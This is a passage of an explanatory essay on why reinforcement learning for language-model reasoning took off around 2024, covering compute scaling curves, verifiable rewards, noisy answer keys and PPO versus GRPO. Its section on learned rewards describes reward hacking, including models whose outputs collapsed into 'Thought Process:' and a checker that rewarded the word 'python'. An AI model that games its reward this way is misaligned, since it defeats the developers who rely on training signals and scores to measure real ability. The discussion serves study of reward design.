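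Once a model has learned from another reasoning model, a much smaller reinforcement learning run can be enough. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under $10^{20}$ operations for reinforcement learning, less than 0.01% of the computing power used for its pretraining. The run lasted only 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 answers per problem. But the model had first been fine-tuned on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Its results therefore show that a little reinforcement learning can improve a model that already reasons at length, but not how much a developer needs to reach that point without such examples. Even with such examples, reinforcement learning can take a lot of computing power. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had learned from R1's reasoning, but its reinforcement learning still took 140,000 processor-hours, more than R1-Zero's.

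Failed experiments and slow software may well have delayed the method, and they help explain why large companies had it first. They do not explain why those companies succeeded only in 2024, unless early runs showed so little sign of progress that nobody continued.

### Whether a short run looks like a failure

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows with compute and described it with an S-shaped curve:

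$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, and $R_C$ is the share of attempts that succeed at that point. $R_0$ is the starting share, and $A$ is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. The exponent $B$ controls how steep the curve is. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, because when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$ the denominator is 2 for any value of $B$.

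| Compute spent | Share of the possible gain, B = 1 | Share of the possible gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 20% | 6% |
| half of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 33% | 20% |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% | 50% |
| twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 67% | 80% |
| four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 80% | 94% |

If the possible gain is 40 percentage points and $B$ is 2, a run that stops at a quarter of the midpoint gains about 2 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. This is the best argument that earlier attempts may have ended too soon. But the curve is weak evidence about the start of training, because the researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours of each run, where the fit was less stable.

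The experiments used more than 400,000 processor-hours in total, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which were kept out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times, and its average success rate gave one point on the curve.

The work had three stages:

1. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 hours, and continued the stable ones for longer.
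2. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put back one old choice at a time in runs of 16,000 hours.
3. They trained with the full recipe for 100,000 hours, about as many processor-hours as R1-Zero took, though on newer and faster processors.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and the scores from the rest of the run closely followed the curve's predictions. The result was similar for a larger mixture-of-experts model, whose progress up to 45,000 GPU-hours was predicted from the first 16,000. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These predictions are good, but they extend each run by a factor of only two or three, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

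Some design choices raised the estimated ceiling, while others mainly helped the model approach it faster.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | much higher | beat the 8-billion model's final score with a sixth of its training compute |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
| More problems per training step | higher | slower at first |
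| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | from 0.52 to 0.61 with the starting recipe | little difference in the full recipe |
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates | much higher with the starting recipe | faster in the full recipe |
| Generating new answers while training continues | about the same | much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | about the same | about the same |

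The effects in the table depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues put the old choices back into ScaleRL one at a time, most runs reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The old update formula lowered the exponent $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the final level. The more precise arithmetic mattered a lot in the starting recipe but little in the full recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because the newer formula tolerates small numerical errors better. Khatri and colleagues kept the more precise arithmetic partly because it still helped the larger model.

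More compute does not help every method, because some level off at low performance however long they run. Small experiments can also mislead, since some methods that did best with little compute fell behind with more. A laboratory in 2023 that relied on a few such experiments might have chosen a method that gained little from scaling up, in which case it lacked a good method as well as compute.

The S-curve may not be the only good description. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well.

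After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-curve predicts. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues point out that the plateau usually lies beyond the range that most training runs reach, so researchers cannot tell from steady gains where those gains will end.

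### From o1 to o3

When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart showing accuracy on AIME rising in a nearly straight line as training compute grew on a logarithmic scale, but the compute axis had no numbers. A chart from the launch of o3 showed o3 with ten times as much compute as o1.

Epoch AI thinks this chart shows compute for reinforcement learning only. The first version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, which would be implausible if the axis included pretraining. If Epoch AI is right, that version used about a thousandth of the finished o1's reinforcement learning compute and already scored well above GPT-4o's 9.3%.

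So with the right base model and recipe, even a run using very little compute would have shown promising results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning achieves nothing until a developer uses a huge amount of compute. The evidence is indirect, though, because OpenAI did not explain the axis and may have fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning before this stage.

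The growth after o1 is easier to credit to reinforcement learning, because OpenAI seems to have kept the same base model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training alone had driven 18 months of gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models' scores on a general capability index with their pretraining loss, and its figures fit this account for o1 and o3. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so later reinforcement learning does not affect it.

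| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and o3 added another 6.5 points with about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. GPT-4.5 had a considerably better base model but scored below both reasoning models. The later gains may not come from compute alone, since o3 could also use tools and OpenAI probably improved its methods and training problems. But this comparison does show that a base model already in use in May 2024 was good enough for o1, and that a better one was not what separated o1 from GPT-4o.

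The philosopher Toby Ord used the slopes of OpenAI's curves to estimate how much accuracy improves with more compute. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. Letting a finished model write longer answers added about 30 points per tenfold increase in length, twice as much. By this estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises accuracy about as much as letting the model think three times as long, since $10^{1/2} \approx 3.2$.

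Ord argues that the early increases brought gains for little extra computing power only because reinforcement learning started from such a low level. The table applies his estimate to a model whose pretraining uses 1 unit of computing power.

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in total cost for the latest tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
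| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Each step up in computing power adds about the same gain in accuracy as long as the straight line continues, but the last step requires far more computing power than the first. o1 and o3 would then be on the early part of the curve, where gains require relatively little computing power.

In a reply, Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often more efficient for problems that a model can already solve that way. But it objects that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the method has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of thinking. Ord's figures therefore summarize one company's early models on one kind of exam reasonably well, but they are a poor basis for a general law.

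### How much compute developers now spend on it

DeepSeek's disclosures give the clearest record of how the share has grown. The figures below cover all post-training, not just reinforcement learning. The first two are ratios of processor time.

| Model | Date | Post-training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | January 2025 | 5.5% |
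| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% |

The last figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which also says that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. Some American companies raised their spending faster. Khatri and colleagues describe a roughly tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, similar to the increase from o1 to o3. xAI's launch presentation in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Yet a month earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that laboratories generally still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining.

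The highest published share from 2026 comes from Cursor, which built its programming model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 instead of training its own base model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the model's compute went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes some continued pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower.

The leading laboratories usually don't give separate figures for each stage of training. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than $10^{26}$ operations in total, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites the company's clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. The limit is nearly 8,000 times R1-Zero's estimated total, so it leaves room for a very large increase.

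*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that giving reinforcement learning a small share of computing power may have been the right choice when models were weaker. The paper studied how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for the weaker base model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller returns, and the best share for reinforcement learning in a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32%.

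If large models follow the same pattern, developers before 2024 had good reason to use most of their compute for pretraining, and better base models later made reinforcement learning worth the money. The growth in reinforcement learning compute would then be partly a result of better base models, not a separate cause. However, a model this small is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the best share for reinforcement learning might not keep growing. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model of training in which pretraining always receives the largest share, while the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls.

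Tenfold increases every few months could not continue for long. Epoch AI's 2025 article estimated that at this pace, compute for reinforcement learning would match that of the largest training runs by about 2026. It would then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. The article based its starting point partly on the old estimate of R1's cost, which was about fifty times too high. A starting point fifty times lower would delay the slowdown by five to eight months if compute grew tenfold every three to five months.

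Compute is also useful only as long as there are suitable problems to train on. Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems of the right difficulty. It also said it was unclear how well the training would carry over to subjects outside mathematics and programming.

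## Tasks with answers that can be checked

A long training run also needs a reward that stays accurate. If the reward has a flaw, more training gives the model more chances to find it, and extra computing power can then make the result worse. Another explanation of the timing starts from this problem:

1. Developers used to rely on rewards from a learned model of human preferences, which a language model can learn to fool in long training.
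2. A program that compares an answer with a known solution is much harder to fool, so it allows runs of thousands of steps.
3. Such runs need many checkable problems of suitable difficulty, and developers had these only by about 2024.

### Why a learned reward breaks down

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers, record which one people prefer, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. The network only approximates people's judgment. If people usually preferred confident, neatly formatted answers, it may give such answers high scores even when they are wrong. A language model trained on these scores can then learn to write that way without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

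Even a flaw in the reward that few answers exploit can come to dominate a model's answers over a long training run. Suppose 30% of a model's ordinary answers are right, and exactly those answers earn the reward. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 is wrong but opens with a phrase that always earns the reward. If each round of training keeps only the rewarded answers, as STaR did, the odds that an answer opens with the phrase grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round.

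| Round | Answers with the phrase | Average reward | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 11% | 38% | 27% |
| 6 | 58% | 71% | 13% |
| 8 | 94% | 96% | 2% |

A developer who stops after two rounds sees nothing wrong, but after eight rounds the reward looks excellent and the model has almost stopped solving problems. Real training would also improve the ordinary answers, so the phrase would spread more slowly.

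DeepSeek saw a milder version of this. When it trained with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It used no learned rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that they are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

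Other groups have had worse results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, training against a model that scores reasoning steps reduced accuracy on school word problems from 71% to 31%. In another, the reward came from a language model that tended to approve anything that opened like a solution. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

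### How a checker can fail

A confident tone does not affect the result of an answer checker, which checks only the final answer, or of unit tests, which check a program's outputs.

Answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, for example when the model writes "0.5" and the stored answer is "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions they reject 42–65%. Unit tests tend to fail by accepting wrong programs, which can pass if there are too few tests. When researchers expanded the tests for one popular set of programming problems 80-fold, models' measured success fell by as much as 29%.

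Whether the model can exploit a checker's errors matters more than how often the checker errs. In one arithmetic experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar flaw was rewarded only half the time, the model did not exploit it. This fits the calculation above, since a trick becomes more common only if it gets more reward than ordinary answers do.

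*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable reward, and that both fixed rules and a language model that compared answers with a reference solution resisted reward hacking. The language model worked well for answers of a phrase or a sentence but not for long pieces of writing. If this is right, a learned model can provide the reward as long as it has a known answer to compare with. However, the survey reports that 5 of 10 training runs with one such judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

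### The problems DeepSeek used

DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning.

| Subject | Problems | What the checker looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | final number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000 | results on hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | chosen option or number |

The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. The science questions have four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the reward 12.5–25% of the time, far more often than on a problem with a numerical answer.

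The list may not be complete. R1-Zero's run used 332,800 questions, counting repeats, over 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. The text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing tasks besides the 17,000 programming problems.

Some of the checkers took work to build. Two programming contest sites do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier language model write programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 of their problems. It kept only the tests that correct submissions passed and faulty ones failed. A laboratory in 2021 would have found it harder to automate test writing, but it could have used the mathematics problems, which needed no generated tests.

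### Tülu 3 and the limits of a good reward

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, an Allen Institute for AI project that appeared two months before R1. They started with Llama 3.1 models that they had already fine-tuned on example answers and human-style preferences. They then gave the models a reward of 10 for each answer that passed a check and 0 for any other. The training set had about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and instructions whose requirements a program can verify.

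Adding a reward model's score to the checker's reward gave worse results on GSM8K than using the checker alone, which supports the case against learned rewards. But the checker did not produce a large improvement in reasoning either.

| Model size | GSM8K, before and after | MATH, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 84.3% → 87.6% | 42.0% → 43.7% |
| 70 billion | 93.5% → 93.5% | 62.3% → 63.0% |
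| 405 billion | 94.2% → 95.5% | 59.9% → 67.3% |

Tülu 3 therefore shows that a clean reward and a base model from 2024 were not enough to produce large gains. Several things could explain the small gains. The 70-billion-parameter model could write at most 2,048 tokens. It also stayed very close to its starting point, which the researchers think was probably because a low learning rate kept each update small. And it had almost nothing left to learn from school word problems.

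### What was new by 2024

The main objection to this explanation is that problems with checkable answers existed well before 2024. GSM8K and MATH appeared in 2021 with answer keys, and STaR checked answers against known solutions in 2022. The explanation holds only if these older problems were too few, too easy or badly selected.

The number of problems grew. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so a run as long as R1-Zero's would have used each one about 45 times. A larger collection lets a model train for longer without such repetition. But DeepSeek took its mathematical training problems only from competitions held before 2023, so another laboratory could have collected many of them two years earlier.

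Whether problems are hard enough for training depends on the model. GPT-J solved about a tenth of GSM8K after STaR's training, so those problems were hard enough for it, and MATH offered harder ones. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu model already solved 93.5% of GSM8K. Harder collections became necessary because models had improved in this way. These collections help explain how training could continue in 2024, but not why it had achieved so little in 2022.

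Selection is the most promising of the three. A developer can have the model attempt every problem several times and keep only those it solves, say, 20–80% of the time. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a problem, the average push that the problem gives to training under DeepSeek's scoring rule is, other things being equal, proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.5 when the model solves the problem half the time, 0.4 at 20% or 80%, and 0.1 at 1%. Keeping only problems in the middle range therefore avoids much wasted computation, though the exact cutoffs of 20% and 80% are arbitrary. Some methods select problems during training instead. DAPO, for example, drops any group of answers that all received the same reward.

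Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with problems at the edge of a small model's competence show that training can fail when problems are poorly selected. But filtering problems by success rate needs no technology that was missing in 2022. Sixteen attempts at each of 26,000 problems come to 416,000 rollouts, about 8% of the number in R1-Zero's run. DeepSeek does not mention such filtering when it describes the problems it used for training, so R1-Zero may have succeeded without it.

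DeepSeek did change its reward around the time reinforcement learning on reasoning began to succeed. It used a learned reward for DeepSeekMath in early 2024 and fixed rules for R1-Zero. The switch may have been essential to R1-Zero's long training run, but DeepSeek or anyone else with an answer key could have made it earlier.

### Gains from random rewards and from a single problem

Some experiments from 2025 cast doubt on whether the reward needs to be accurate at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including worthless ones, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The model scored 49.4% before training.

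| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training a model repeatedly on a single problem, a method from Wang and colleagues (2025), achieved 89% of the gain from the full training set (second row). Rewarding answers by coin flip achieved 74%, although coin flips carry no information about which answers are right. If these results held generally, the lack of a large collection of problems or a reliable checker could not explain why reinforcement learning on reasoning did not succeed earlier.

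These results do not hold for all models. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse, so something about Qwen must account for much of the effect.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from coin-flip rewards to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. Many random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, and doing so more often may raise its score.

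This explanation is still disputed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found the clipping effect too small to matter and reported gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Liu and colleagues found that an unsuitable template alone can reduce Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to zero. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper from the team that ran the random-reward experiments, reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outscore the untrained model when the latter is given a standard prompt or a few examples.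 By that standard, a 21-point gain from random rewards may reflect very little new reasoning.

### Whether Qwen had already seen the test

Another reply is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi report that on a new test free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam held after Qwen2.5-Math's release.

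A model that can reproduce a question probably remembers its answer too, though this is not proof. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with worthless rewards leads Qwen to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. If so, training changes how readily the model uses what it memorized, which would also explain why training on one problem is nearly enough.

Memorization may not be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, with or without an added instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply between the two versions, although neither contained a problem. In another comparison, two OLMo-2 models learned from the same answers and the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other. The effect therefore depends on both the starting model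 and the behavior the prompt elicits from it.

Contamination is a poor explanation for R1's success. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its pretraining data because they overlapped with mathematics tests, though it admits that reworded problems could have slipped through. More convincingly, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its release, while GPT-4o solved 2.0. The random-reward results therefore cast doubt on experiments that use Qwen and older tests, but they are weak evidence against R1-Zero. That doubt affects much of the evidence in this field, since Qwen was used in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

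### How accurate the reward has to be

Many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, which is a simpler explanation for the gain from them. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had labeled as incorrect and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checker had rejected a correct answer written in a different form. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, along with a second model as judge and some manual review, removed 16.4% of the data.

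Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems whose labels were actually wrong. Its MATH-500 score was 9 points lower than after training on correct labels, and no better than after training that rewarded only the answer's format. When they used random whole numbers as the answer key, the model's scores fell by 6.7 to 27.8 points from where they started, depending on the test. A random key is worse than assigning rewards by coin flip because it almost never matches a correct answer, so nearly every reward goes to a wrong one.

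*Rate or Fate?* offers a way to compare such errors. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of right answers that the checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

is how much more often a right answer earns the reward than a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training works whenever $J$ is above zero, only more slowly when it is small. At zero the reward gives no direction, and below zero wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors matched this prediction.

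| Reward | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, same test | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Checker with 40% of its verdicts reversed | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the verdicts were reversed, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4. The formula also cannot explain why Qwen improved when rewards were assigned by coin flip. Because it assumes that errors are random, it cannot predict what happens with a judge whose errors the model can learn to trigger.

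*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar differences between models when it replaced part of the answer key with the model's own most common mistakes. Wrong labels on up to 30% of the problems did little harm in most cases. Qwen tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama got worse at 50%, and so did Qwen on problems about graphs. But Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with only 10% wrong labels. When they corrected 372 of 600 real training problems on writing database queries, models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher.

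Long training works badly without an outside answer key. Some methods instead treat the model's own most common answer as correct, which can work well on small sets of problems. In one larger run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. The study found that every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable setups. R1-Zero trained against known answers for ten times as long and was still improving. An outside answer key does seem necessary for runs of that length, but researchers have had one for school and competition mathematics since 2021.

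## Simpler training algorithms

Checking an answer against an answer key produces one score for the whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. The training algorithm must then determine which of those tokens to make more likely. Before 2024, researchers often added components to help with this: a critic that estimated how a half-finished answer would turn out, a reward model that graded each step, or a tree search that tried many continuations. According to the last of the five explanations, these components caused the delay because they had to evaluate unfinished reasoning, which gets harder as answers grow longer. On this view, training became reliable only when developers removed them.

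### PPO and GRPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) was the standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences. It trains the language model together with a second network, called the critic. The language model writes the answer, and after each token the critic estimates the reward that the answer will eventually earn. If the estimate rises after a token, PPO tends to make the model more likely to choose that token in the same context.

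DeepSeek's scoring rule belongs to an algorithm without a critic, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the company introduced with DeepSeekMath in February 2024. Suppose four rollouts on the pencil problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.58 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73$$

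Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, even if the token is part of a mistake. Suppose one of the three correct rollouts first writes 7 × 12 = 74, then corrects this to 84 and finishes with 69. The table compares the two algorithms on this rollout, using made-up critic estimates and treating each step as a single token. PPO has a setting, λ (lambda), that controls how much it relies on the critic. At 0 it relies on the critic's next estimate, and at 1 it uses the actual outcome.

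| Step | Critic's estimate | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 7 × 12 = 74 | falls from 0.75 to 0.20 | −0.55 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| Corrects it to 84 | rises from 0.20 to 0.90 | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.58 |
| Subtracts 15 to get 69 | 0.90, then a reward of 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.58 |

The λ = 0 column shows why a critic is appealing. PPO discourages the mistake and encourages the correction, while GRPO encourages both equally. GRPO can learn to avoid the mistake only by averaging over many rollouts, which works because rollouts with the mistake fail more often.

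But the critic's figure of 0.20 has to match the model's actual chance of reaching 69 after writing 74, which depends on how often the model corrects such errors. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this chance is especially hard to predict in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The chance also changes during training. If the model learns to fix most of its slips, a critic that still gives 0.20 will penalize them too heavily.

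The critic also takes a lot of memory and compute, because it is usually about as large as the language model. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for departing from the reference model. These penalties add up over an answer, and DeepSeek suspects that this discourages long answers. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward and applies it separately.

### How one setting changes the comparison

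Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the critic's estimate after token $t$, with the actual reward replacing the estimate at the end. PPO usually computes the token's advantage as

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With λ below 1, changes further ahead count for less, so the final reward has almost no direct influence on the early tokens of a long answer.

| Distance from the final reward | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 | Weight at λ = 1 |
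|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 tokens | practically zero | 0.004% | 100% |

When λ in generalized advantage estimation is 0.95, the advantage of most tokens in a long answer depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates over the next few dozen tokens. When λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's current estimate. GRPO's calculation is similar, but it subtracts the group's mean reward instead and divides by the group's standard deviation.

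DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but nearly matched GRPO with λ at 1. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needs less tuning and no memory for a critic. The comparison therefore supports GRPO as the more convenient choice, but it isn't evidence that GRPO made a new level of reasoning possible.

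In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance explain why the usual settings fail. They trace the λ of 0.95 to video games and simulated robots, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their total is noisy. A lower λ reduces that noise, but when the only reward comes at the end of a long answer, it mostly removes the signal.

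The ByteDance researchers found a second problem: developers usually initialize the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its estimates rise as the text nears completion, so early tokens look like improvements whatever they contain. In the ByteDance runs, the model's answers became much shorter and its AIME scores fell.

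The researchers corrected both faults. They first trained the critic on answers from a fixed copy of the language model until the critic's estimates were accurate. They then used λ = 1 to train the critic and a λ slightly below 1 to train the language model. All the runs below started from Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on a few dozen examples of the answer format.

| Algorithm, with 8,000 tokens of context | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
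|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| PPO with both repairs | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

With 16,000 tokens of context, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. *VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance project, made seven changes to PPO and raised the same base model's score from 5% to 60%. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, reached 50%. Without the critic's pretraining, VAPO's score fell to 11%.

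The most complicated algorithm of the group did best, contrary to the simplicity argument. The evidence comes from one company, one base model and mainly one exam, so it does not prove that critics are better in general, but it does show that they can work on long answers. The simplicity argument is right that PPO's usual settings failed on long answers, but removing the critic was only one possible remedy.

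### Open-Reasoner-Zero and older algorithms

Plain PPO can also work without these repairs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with λ at 1, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no penalty for departing from a reference model. They started the critic from the base model instead of a reward model. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with its own method, so the results are easy to compare.

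| Test | DeepSeek's run | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 55.5% |

The differences are too small to favor either algorithm. Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but their steps were much larger. Each step used 64 answers to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 rollouts, compared with 512 in each of DeepSeek's. Their 1,200 steps therefore used about 9.8 million rollouts, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's roughly 10,000 steps. Their PPO worked well enough, but it was not clearly more efficient.

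They also found that λ = 0.95 made training slower and less stable. Unlike the ByteDance team, they got their best results with λ = 1 for the language model too. In the ByteDance experiments, that setting gave 29.4%, compared with 41.9% at λ = 0.99. The best value evidently depends on the rest of the setup, which is a reason to expect that some early attempts failed because they were badly tuned.

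Changing the algorithm made little difference here. The base model mattered much more at DeepSeek, where reinforcement learning worked on the large models but not the small ones.

A further problem for the explanation is that a laboratory that had trouble with PPO in 2022 already had simpler methods to choose from. GRPO appeared in 2024, but its main idea is much older. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes a sampled action more or less likely according to its reward and needs no critic. In 2019 Wouter Kool and colleagues described a version that compares each sample's reward with the average of the others, which is close to GRPO without dividing by the spread of the rewards. STaR, which filtered for correct answers, also worked without a critic.

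### Step-by-step rewards and tree search

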